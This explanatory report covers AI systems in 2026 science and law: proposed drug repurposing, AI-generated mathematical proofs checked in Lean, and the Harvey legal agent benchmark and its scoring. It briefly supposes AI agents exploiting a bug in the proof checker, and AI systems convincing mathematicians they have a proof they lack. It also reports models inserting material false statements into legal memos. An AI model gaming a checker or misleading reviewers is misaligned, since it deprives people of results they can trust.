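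Gottweis and colleagues respond that the patients in that trial had relapsed or resistant disease after heavy treatment, whereas Co-Scientist suggested using the drug early, in patients who had not yet had chemotherapy. But the same article also reports that Co-Scientist later identified frail, heavily pretreated patients as the drug's niche, because binimetinib interacts less with common antifungal medicines than some current treatments do. Fewer interactions would make it easier to give to these patients but would not make it effective against their disease, and only a trial could show whether either group benefits.

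Ripasudil has an advantage because doctors have already used it in the eye. That experience provides some evidence about its safety, but doesn't show whether getting cells to swallow more debris would preserve sight. KL001 is further from clinical use because nobody has given it to a person.

Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, is much further along in human testing. It completed a Phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients. The results appeared in 2025, and a Phase 3 trial began in September 2026. Phase 3 trials are large comparisons that follow smaller trials in people and usually provide the main evidence for approval. Neither Co-Scientist's nor Robin's proposals have reached those smaller trials as treatments for the new diseases.

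Even so, the start of a Phase 3 trial is not evidence that the drug works. Proposing a treatment is also much quicker than testing it in patients. FutureHouse went from the first idea for Robin to a submitted paper in two and a half months, while a trial of a drug for a slowly progressing disease has to show that people do better over months or years. Google DeepMind expects the gap between ideas and tests to widen as agents make hypotheses easier to generate, because cells still need time to grow and experiments still need laboratory space.

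## Mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026

Mathematicians can test a proof without laboratory experiments, and a computer can now check every step. In 2026 AI systems used this advantage to settle several famous open problems. The proofs are correct, so the interesting questions are who did which part of the work and what was new.

### What a proof checker settles

Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean, a proof-checking language, at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved.

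Formal proofs spell out details that mathematicians normally leave to the reader, so writing them used to take teams of volunteers. AI systems can now write them. Anthropic produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem about a week before the September post, and hardly anybody remarked on it.

Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. But Lean checks the statement as typed, which may differ from the one mathematicians care about. For example, the unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Lean statement in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* specifies ordinary straight-line distance. The problem becomes trivial under another distance mathematicians use, the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps between two points. If 50 points lie on a vertical line and 50 on a parallel line one unit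 to the right, all at heights between 0 and 1, then every point on the left is exactly one unit from every point on the right. This gives 2,500 pairs, or *n*²/4 in general. Lean would accept a proof of this, and a careless reader might take it as a disproof of the real conjecture.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement, and every definition behind it, with the conjecture. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, but Tian and Narayanan warn that it can still be difficult, and that the libraries a proof uses may contain hidden problems. They also describe a sensible division of labor in a paper on noisy channels, for which Durcik, Fraccaroli and Roos wrote the theorem statements in Lean themselves and had Codex generate the formal proofs.

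Readers also need to know which results the formal proof covers. OpenAI's public collection contains one manuscript on the Courtade–Kumar conjecture and another on the related Hellinger conjecture. The collection's notes on Lean document a formal proof for the first manuscript but not the second.

Bugs in Lean are a smaller worry. One reader of Computational Complexity got the impression from people who know the software that its bugs matter only in examples built to exploit them. Another reader replied that a group of unsupervised AI agents might find such a bug and use it.

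### Ten problems that people had already solved

A proof checker also can't show whether a result is new. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to ten (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, the model had found solutions that were already in the literature. Bloom, who called the announcement a "dramatic misrepresentation", had listed the problems as open only because he himself knew of no paper that solved them.

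Checking the ten solutions in Lean would not have revealed the mistake, because all ten could have been correct. The mistake was to treat one person's list as a complete survey of the literature. A-Lab's developers similarly relied on a search that missed earlier reports of their compounds. Finding a forgotten solution may save somebody months of work, but it is a different achievement from solving the problem.

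AI systems later solved some of the easier Erdős problems. Bloom disagreed with people who concluded from this that all Erdős problems were trivia that nobody had seriously tried, and on April 16, 2026, he published a list of ten that mathematicians had studied hard for decades, including the unit distance problem. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, and recalls in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that he was surprised when it took about a month. His list is valuable evidence because he had described the unit distance problem as important and unsolved before he knew that a machine would solve it.

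### The unit distance problem

Points in a straight line, one unit apart, give *n* − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid gives about 2*n*. In 1946 Erdős got more out of the grid by choosing a different distance. In a grid of whole-number points, a point has four neighbors at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25. Shrink the grid to a fifth of its size and those distances become 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs. Larger grids allow distances with more neighbors, and the number of pairs grows like

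$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

where *C* is a constant. The exponent is larger than 1 but sinks toward 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that the number of pairs can't grow faster than *n*^(4/3), and neither bound had improved much since.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed number δ greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with at least

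$$n^{1+\delta}$$

unit distances, so the exponent no longer sinks to 1.

The guaranteed gain appears only with enormous numbers of points. In a simplified proof, Alon and eight colleagues get a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With that value, the formula overtakes the 2*n* of the plain grid only when *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin of Princeton, one of those colleagues, soon raised δ to 0.014, according to Computational Complexity's *Two Erdos Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026). That lowers the crossover to about 2 × 10²¹ points. The conjecture is false despite these large numbers because it concerns how the count grows as *n* increases.

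### How the construction works

The new construction starts from another way of describing Erdős's grid. Treat the point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The whole-number points become the Gaussian integers, which factor into primes much as ordinary integers do. The number 5, which is prime among ordinary integers, factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and dividing one factor by the other gives

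$$\frac{2+i}{2-i} = \frac{3+4i}{5}$$

This number has length 1, so two points that differ by it are one unit apart. The primes 13 and 17 also split into two factors and give more numbers of length 1. Erdős's construction amounts to using many such primes together.

OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and let the number system grow. A mathematician who wanted to improve on Erdős's bound might instead replace the Gaussian integers with a more complicated number system and again use more and more primes. Sawin explains that this looks hopeless because any fixed system gives the same bound, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters.

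In the simplified proof, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose one prime, such as 101, and a sequence of ever larger number systems in which it splits as far as possible. In a system of size *f*, it splits into *f* pairs of factors.
2. Each pair offers *k* + 1 ways to combine powers of its two factors, so there are (*k* + 1)^*f* combinations in all. Dividing suitable combinations by one another gives at least (*k* + 1)^*f*/*h* numbers of length 1. Here *h*, the class number, measures how badly unique factorization fails in the system.
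3. If *h* grew too fast, it would cancel the gain. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of number systems in which *h* is at most *r*^(2*f*), for a fixed *r*. Choosing *k* much larger than *r*² leaves plenty of numbers of length 1.
4. Each number in the system corresponds to a point with *f* complex coordinates. Take all the points in a bounded region and keep one coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in the plane. The special numbers have length 1 in every coordinate, so points that differ by one of them remain a unit apart.

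The set has at most *A*^*f* points and roughly *B*^*f* or more unit distances, where *B* is larger than *A* and neither depends on *f*. The exponent is then at least log *B*/log *A*, which stays above 1 however large the set becomes.

The model's own proof used many primes instead of one and needed a more delicate balance between them. Alon and colleagues call this unnecessarily subtle. Sawin thought of using a single prime after reading the model's version.

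### Who checked the proof, and what OpenAI disclosed

Lijie Chen ran the model at OpenAI, and his colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result. They then asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who knew the theory of these towers, to check it too. He soon convinced himself it was correct. The nine outside mathematicians, including Litt and the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, wrote a complete proof that takes a few pages and assumes a graduate course or two in number theory. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument.

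Ding and colleagues rank human experts well below proof checkers as verifiers, but specialists who rebuild a short proof step by step are much harder to mislead than reviewers who only rate an idea.

OpenAI was less open about how the model had reached the proof.

| | What OpenAI or the nine mathematicians disclosed | What OpenAI's announcement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | OpenAI tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems | The size of the collection and the results on the others |
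| System | A general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training in mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proofs | The training data and the computing power used |
| Prompts | Nothing beyond the choice of problem | The wording |
| Attempts | The model generated the proof "in one shot", and OpenAI later measured success rates at different amounts of computing | The number of runs before the successful one |
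| Human editing | People improved the exposition with Codex | The text before editing |
| Reasoning | An abridged version | The full record |

Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University, complained to the New York Times that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing. This slightly overstates the case, since OpenAI did describe the kind of model and how the problem came up, but his complaint about prompts and resources is fair. Ochigame co-wrote the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which urges mathematicians to disclose the AI tools they use and to cite the earlier work the tools may have drawn on.

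"One shot" is also ambiguous. It suggests that the model wrote the proof in a single run without help, but that run may not have been the first. The unreported number of attempts doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but it does affect what the result implies about the model. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, points out that readers don't see all the times AI systems offered wrong proofs. Litt adds that the best autonomous results so far have come from running models on whole lists of problems, some of which they solved. The success rates that OpenAI measured afterwards don't make up for the missing number, since the company chose this problem for the measurement because its model had already solved it.

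Some evidence suggests that the success was not a fluke. *AI 170 lack of executive order* reports that Anthropic's Mythos can also solve the problem, sometimes with OpenAI's argument and sometimes with a different one.

The commentator Gary Marcus argues that the proof was AI-assisted rather than AI-generated. Computational Complexity calls it AI-generated, relying on the nine mathematicians, but suggests there may be a continuum between the two. Separating the stages of the work resolves most of the disagreement. People selected the problems, checked the proof and improved its presentation. The decision to look for a counterexample came from the model, which also found one and proved that it worked.

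### How much of the disproof was new?

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said of the tools that "the model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (Scientific American, *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). Mathematicians had already used the same kind of tower to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument to produce special elements of a number system. The new step was to let the size of the number system go to infinity in a problem about points in a plane.

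Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, had come close. He had briefly tried to build a counterexample from a family of number systems of limited size. He also thought of using larger and larger systems, but found them intimidating because there are many ways to set up the calculation and most lead nowhere. Bloom thinks a human discoverer would have needed an unlikely combination: spending serious time on the problem, trying to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, expecting other number systems to help, and knowing enough about them to finish the job. Wood believes the experts who studied the model's proof could have found the counterexample themselves with about the same effort. However, nobody had a reason to bring them together until the model had produced it.

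Gowers suggests measuring this kind of difficulty by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. "Look for a counterexample" would normally count as one bit of information, but it counts for more here because almost everybody expected the conjecture to be true. Another useful hint would be "Try number systems of increasing size, but keep the primes small." He guesses that the whole series would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on a related Erdős problem, which introduced several surprising ideas. Gowers admits that the measure is informal, but it separates the number of new ideas a solution needs from how famous the problem is and how long it has been open. This problem was famous and had been open for 80 years, but its solution needed few new ideas.

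Gowers would still have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. It has already led to more mathematics. Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues used similar techniques to solve another Erdős problem, the sum-product conjecture, which Bloom had thought about a good deal before. He told New Scientist that people try harder once they know something might be possible.

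### VP ≠ VNP

Gowers at first misheard the news and spent an evening believing that AI had proved Erdős right. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Six months later, two companies' models proved a theorem about every possible method of calculation, which can't be done by finding an example.

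The theorem concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), they are

$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent both add up products that take one number from each row and column, and they differ only in their plus and minus signs. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The determinant has a shortcut that avoids listing them, but nobody had found one for the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists, which is now called the VP ≠ VNP conjecture. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) describes VP as the class of formulas that a small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute, and VNP as a wider class that includes the permanent.

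Proving the conjecture required showing that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent of an *m* × *m* table eventually exceeds every fixed power of *m*. According to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, nobody had proved a lower bound beyond about *m*² log *m* in more than forty years. That is only about log *m* times the number of entries in the table.

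Anthropic posted its proof on November 23, 2026, and OpenAI posted a second proof 3 hours and 47 minutes later. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) gives Anthropic's account of the work. An internal Claude model discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation, and the paper names only Claude as its author. Lean had checked every step before any mathematician had read the whole proof.

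People's part in verifying the proof is therefore to read the statement and its definitions. A formal statement about the permanent alone, for example, would be false in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Plus and minus are the same in those systems, so the permanent equals the determinant and has a shortcut. Anthropic's theorem covers every number system of the usual kind, including these, so a proof has to use a different formula from VNP for them.

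The second proof makes a misstatement less likely, because the two companies would have had to make compatible mistakes. An error in a shared library could still affect both proofs. The second proof also weakens the case that either model achieved something that would not have happened without it. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

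This result is better evidence of new technique than the unit distance result. Tom Gur of Cambridge told New Scientist that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' earlier methods. It does not settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, which concerns ordinary computers that can do more with numbers than add and multiply them. Varun Kanade of Oxford expects that question to need new mathematics.

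### Credit for earlier human work

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted his own progress with Levent Alpöge, which built on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. Both groups used Lean, and Buckmaster held back one result because its formal check had not finished. Computational Complexity observes that mathematicians now use Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up in a form others can follow.

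The question of whose ideas made a result possible, which a time stamp can't settle, came up again with quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. On October 26 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions with a million-dollar prize each. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it depends on.

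The two findings are compatible because a formal proof doesn't need a bibliography to be valid, but missing citations make originality harder to judge. Wood had the same complaint about the unit distance paper. She says that when a human author doesn't cite closely related work, mathematicians assume that the author didn't know it and had the idea independently. They can't assume this of a model that has, in some sense, read everything. Wang thinks the abridged reasoning indicates that the model probably used papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna on towers of number systems. Without the abridged reasoning, nobody would have known to ask whether the model had used those papers.

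### A division of labor stated by the authors

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song were unusually direct about their use of AI. Their paper of November 23, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solves the old problem of finding the cheapest way to connect everything in a network, given *m* possible links with costs. Two earlier methods came close, according to University of Illinois lecture notes. Karger, Klein and Tarjan's method of 1995 runs in time proportional to *m* but relies on random choices. Chazelle's method of 2000 needs no randomness, but its running time is *m* multiplied by the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it is practically constant.

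In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three authors as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The authors verified, simplified and clarified the result. Their account is more informative than a general acknowledgement of AI assistance because it identifies the stage the AI was responsible for. By contrast, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a related paper that cites theirs, credits Gemini Neon and GPT Sol with help in the writing.

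The practical gain is tiny, and even the theoretical novelty is peculiar. In 2002 Pettie and Ramachandran published a method and proved that, up to a constant factor, it is as fast as any method that uses no randomness and works only by comparing costs, but they couldn't determine how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing costs, then the 2002 method already ran in linear time and only the proof was missing.

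| Result | What AI did | What people did | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Found the construction and proved it | Selected the problems, edited and simplified the proof | OpenAI staff, then outside mathematicians |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic's proof) | Found the proof, wrote the paper and the Lean version | Posed the conjecture, improved the presentation | Lean |
| Yang–Mills existence | Produced the proof | Did earlier work on which it rests | A proof checker, then a committee of experts |
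| Spanning trees | Generated the main ideas | Verified, simplified and clarified them | The authors |

### First Proof

These results are a selected sample, because they became known only after they succeeded. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians, including Mohammed Abouzaid, Martin Hairer and Daniel Spielman, tried to avoid that problem with First Proof, a test of ten questions fixed in advance and taken from their own research. They had answered each question but had not published the answers, which they kept encrypted for about a week. An AI system had to produce a proof without relying on people for mathematical ideas or for help in isolating the core of the problem.

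OpenAI initially thought six of its model's ten answers were probably correct, but withdrew one after mathematicians commented on it. Its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand proofs after expert feedback, and chosen the best of several attempts. Some of this help is hard to reconcile with the rules, and OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a proper evaluation. Google DeepMind reported six correct answers from its agent Aletheia, which worked without human help, but the experts it consulted disagreed about one.

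The answers were hard to grade because they were ordinary written proofs. An official solution doesn't settle whether a different argument is valid, and few people know enough about each question to judge. Formal proofs would have removed most disputes, but someone would first have had to state ten research questions in Lean without mistakes. The results also measure the systems of February, which were much weaker than those that proved VP ≠ VNP in November.

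### Fields without a proof checker

OpenAI argues that the abilities behind the unit distance proof, such as keeping a long argument coherent and connecting distant fields, should also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. That is plausible, especially since the model was not built for mathematics. But users also need to know which outputs to rely on, and for the proof, that depended on mathematics being unusually easy to check.

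Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers to hard questions and 10 are right. In mathematics, a proof checker with the correct formal statements can pick out those 10 and reject the rest. If the only check is an expert who approves every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, the expert would approve about 60 answers, of which about 50 would be wrong. A model that is right equally often in two fields can therefore be far less useful in the one that lacks a reliable check.

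A proof checker isn't always necessary. Outside experts confirmed the unit distance proof by reading it, which they could do quickly because every premise was in the proof itself or in the literature. But Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI systems to convince people that they have a proof than to find one, and she thinks mathematicians are not prepared for this.

Outside mathematics, even a perfect logic checker would settle only part of a question. It could confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. For example, it could not establish that a cell line responds to a drug, that next year's sales will match a forecast, or that a court will read a contract clause as its drafter intended.

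## Legal work: Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

A partner at a law firm reads a memo for omissions as well as mistakes, because no proof checker can verify it. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, has tried to turn this kind of review into a test that software can apply. It released the test, the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), on May 6, 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes the benchmark.

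### One task from start to finish

One task concerns the fictional purchase of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. Business contracts often contain a change-of-control clause, which may let the other party cancel or renegotiate if the company gets a new owner. The buyer's lawyers need to find these clauses before the deal closes.

The agent receives background on the deal, a data room (the folder of documents that a seller opens to a buyer) and a short request from a partner. Instructions in LAB average about fifty words. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* shows the instructions for a similar task, which tell the agent to review the contracts and an internal memo and "prepare a comprehensive deal team report". The Crestview data room holds eight important contracts and other documents that may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan.

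According to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, one of the benchmark's leaderboards, the agent can read, write and edit files, search for files and for text inside them, and run commands. It also has guides to producing Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents, but no internet access. It must hand in a memo with a summary, an analysis of each contract, a severity rating for each risk and advice on reducing it.

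The rubric for the Crestview task has 57 criteria, covering nine legal issues that the designers planted in the files. One fairly simple criterion requires the report to state that the Pinnacle license stops being exclusive after a change of control. A harder one requires reconciling definitions of "change of control" that differ between contracts.

At launch, LAB had about 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and just over 75,000 grading criteria, or about 60 per task. Harvey started from matters that practicing lawyers had handled and split them into jobs that a partner would give an associate, a more junior lawyer. According to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, practicing attorneys wrote the rubrics. Grupen and colleagues say a "document and scenario generation pipeline" helped them produce tasks on this scale. Language models grade the work one criterion at a time.

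### Sixty criteria and no partial credit

LAB uses all-pass scoring, so a task counts as done only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that covers eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the economics of the deal or surface after it closes.

If an agent meets each of 60 criteria with the same probability, and its errors are independent, its chance of meeting them all at 95% and at 99% per criterion is

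$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.05 \qquad 0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$$

An agent that is right 95% of the time therefore completes about 5% of tasks. Most of the rise in the headline score comes after the agent gets nearly everything right.

Real errors are not independent. An agent that never opens the Pinnacle license will fail every criterion about it, which concentrates errors in fewer tasks and leaves more tasks with none. Gemini 4 Argon, the leader on Vals AI's table, meets 96.3% of criteria. It would complete about 10% of tasks if its errors were independent, and about 71% if the criteria for each of nine issues always passed or failed together. It actually completes 27%, which is much closer to the figure for independent errors, so it probably misses scattered details more often than whole issues.

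If each task has about 60 criteria, Argon misses an average of 2.2 per task, or about three in each document that fails. A partner could fix three small faults quickly, but would have to find them first.

All-pass scoring also fails a task for missing any criterion, however minor. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) cites a rubric of 73 criteria, one of which requires the executive summary to include the total contract value of $43.2 million. Omitting that figure from the summary is a much smaller fault than missing a clause that lets the company's largest customer leave. Harvey's argument about the eight risks justifies strict scoring for serious omissions but is much less convincing for a detail of presentation.

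In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate test of legal research, attorneys gave each criterion a weight from one to three. Only about 41% of failed answers missed a criterion with the top weight, though many of the others still lacked something substantive, such as a required statute. Harvey could also publish the share of tasks in which the agent met every serious criterion. A law firm would learn more from that figure than from either the all-pass rate or the average.

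Lawyers may also disagree about quality in ways that no list of criteria captures. Guha (2026) argues this in *LegalBench2* and names LAB among the benchmarks that treat quality as a matter of right or wrong. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the point in *JudgmentBench*, using 30 tasks from an earlier Harvey benchmark. They had a model write documents at three intended levels of quality, then asked 51 lawyers to score some with Harvey's rubrics and compare others in pairs. The direct comparisons favored the document intended to be better 67% of the time, while the rubric scores did so 54% of the time, barely above chance.

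However, the better documents were usually longer, and Yang and colleagues associate length with about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. The older rubrics also differ from LAB's. Still, Harvey supplied the tasks and one of its employees co-wrote the study, so the company had no obvious reason to want this result.

### From 7% to 27% in six months

Harvey published its first scores on May 26, in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, by Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026). Every model completed fewer than 10% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) introduced a separate version in July, in which 13 of 28 models completed no tasks. There are now several versions with different tasks, scaffolds and judges.

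| Version | Tasks | Grading | Best all-pass score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, May 2026 | Held-out set | Average over judges from several model families | Claude Opus 4.7, 7.1% |
| Artificial Analysis v1.0, July | 120 private | One judge | Claude Fable 5, 14.2% |
| Vals AI v1.1, November 19 | 120 private | Average of two judges | Gemini 4 Argon, 27.1% |
| Artificial Analysis v1.1, includes November models | 120 private | Three judges, and no credit for work with a serious invented or false statement | Astra for Law 6.2, 20.8% |
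| Mercor, undated | 1,749 public, including contract work added in June | A model judge | 27.4% |

The rise from 7% to 27% is a less precise measure of progress than it appears. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because no agent could have met them. Under all-pass scoring, one such criterion makes a whole task impossible to pass. If each of the 17 was in a different task, 14% of the 120 tasks had been impossible. Vals AI also fixed a bug that had hidden tracked changes from the judges, who needed to see them to grade edited contracts.

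Comparisons within one version of the benchmark are safer. On Vals AI's table, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, completed 7.1% of tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, completed 16.3%. Artificial Analysis found a similar rise, from 8.6% to 15.0%. OpenAI's models, at least, made real and fast progress over those two months.

Costs vary widely. In May the leader cost about $51 and took 22 minutes per task. In November Muse Ember completed 25% of Vals AI's tasks at 12 cents each.

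### Why some strong models rank low

Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads AA-Briefcase, the test of office work, but ranks 28th of 44 on Vals AI's legal table. Claude Fable 5.2 is 37th, and GPT-6.2 Astra is 12th, behind several much cheaper models.

All-pass scoring is part of the explanation, because it magnifies small differences. GPT-6.2 Astra meets 94.6% of criteria, 1.7 points below Gemini 4 Argon, but its task completion rate is 11 points lower. With 120 tasks, Argon's score is also uncertain by about four points either way, so the order of the top models is weak evidence of which is better.

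A rubric mostly rewards what a document contains. A model that makes many assertions can meet more criteria, and its false statements may lose it no points if no criterion covers them. Artificial Analysis' newer version checks each document against the source files and gives no credit if it finds a material hallucination, meaning an invented or false statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point.

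| Model | Vals AI: tasks completed | Artificial Analysis: tasks completed | Criteria met (Artificial Analysis) | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 95.1% | 0.89 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 91.5% | 0.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

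If hallucinations occurred at random, a model averaging 0.62 per task would produce none in *e*^(−0.62), or 54%, of its documents. Counting only those documents would reduce Muse Wonder Full's 23.3% to about 12.6%, close to the 13.1% that Artificial Analysis found. The same adjustment would hardly lower the scores of OpenAI's models. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis use different scaffolds and judges, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra ranks low at Vals AI mainly because that table gives no credit for avoiding false statements.

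This doesn't explain Fable 5.2, which scores poorly in both tables. It misses more criteria than the leaders and makes more false statements than OpenAI's models. One company's scaffold is unlikely to be the cause, because the other company's result is also low. A lack of legal knowledge is also unlikely, because the slightly older Fable 5.1 nearly matches the leader on Vals AI's legal research test.

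Training on similar tasks may account for more of the ranking. Harvey trained Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on about 1,750 tasks built like those in LAB. The resulting model, Harvey Tenet, completed almost twice as many held-out tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points. Any developer could do something similar, since the public tasks and rubrics are free to download. Muse Ember's high score at such a low price would fit this explanation, though it doesn't prove it.

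Such training leaves the held-out tasks secret, so it isn't contamination in the strict sense. But a score then depends partly on how well a model has learned what earns points under Harvey's rubrics. A law firm whose partners want something different may benefit less from the training.

### Who publishes the tests

Harvey writes the benchmark, sells legal agents and now trains a model that it says placed second on it. LawNext, a legal technology site, put the company's valuation at $11 billion in May and cautioned that LAB's definition of good legal work reflects choices by Harvey's team. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark independently but developed the hallucination check with Harvey.

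Thomson Reuters has an even more direct interest in CoCoBench, because it wrote the test and used it to evaluate CoCounsel Legal, which it sells. Alexander (2026), who works there, says in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* that more than 100 legal experts contributed to the test. In one task, the agent must research the claims and possible defenses in an antitrust complaint against a client and write the client a memo.

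In August, Alexander (2026) reported in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* that experienced attorneys had reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 of these tasks. Thomson Reuters estimated that each task would take a lawyer six hours on average; CoCounsel took less than eight minutes. The attorneys judged CoCounsel's answer stronger than the expert-written reference on nearly 40% of the tasks.

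This is a more natural question than whether a memo meets 57 criteria, and attorneys are better placed than a model to answer it. The result also means that CoCounsel's answer was no better than the reference on just over 60% of tasks, and Alexander doesn't say how many of those were ties and how many were losses. He also doesn't say whether the attorneys knew which answer was CoCounsel's. If they did, they could have favored it because it was their employer's or client's product, or judged it more harshly because it was AI.

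Alexander's most useful point is about misattribution, where a system makes a correct statement but cites a real case that doesn't support it. This error is harder to notice than an invented case because a lawyer who searches for the cited case will find it.

*Legal Research Bench* comes from Vals AI. According to Sacra, Vals sells software for testing AI products, so it benefits if customers believe that models need outside testing. It doesn't sell a legal assistant. Fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed the benchmark's 413 questions, and each question took about four hours of attorney time. The agents search case law and the web. An answer fails if it misses a required element, or if a cited web address is invalid or doesn't lead to the authority claimed.

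In the original results of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct. Without search tools, it scored 8.7%. By November 5, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.8%. Every model did worse on questions that required reconciling conflicting legal authorities.

Research questions have 9.4 criteria on average, far fewer than LAB's tasks, so the higher scores do not show that agents are better at research than at the work in LAB. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would answer about 62% of the research questions correctly but complete only about 5% of LAB's tasks.

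### How would associates score?

LAB, like AA-Briefcase, has no human baseline. I doubt most associates would pass every criterion on a first draft. Law firms have partners review drafts because they expect mistakes, so LAB applies the standard of finished work to first drafts.

LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that lawyers averaged 71% for accuracy on 210 legal research questions, while four AI products averaged 80%. The lawyers did better on roughly a third of the question types, particularly those that called for close interpretation. The test was much less demanding than LAB, and the three largest legal research companies did not take part.

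Even flawless work might not score 100%. If a judge wrongly failed just 1% of satisfied criteria at random, a perfect document with 60 criteria would pass only 55% of the time. Drozdov and colleagues compared their model judge with attorneys and found that it wrongly failed 7% of the criteria. The attorneys agreed with one another on only 83.4% of them. LAB's judges must wrongly fail fewer than 7%, or no model could meet 96% of its criteria, but even a 1% rate would lower a perfect document's pass rate to 55%.

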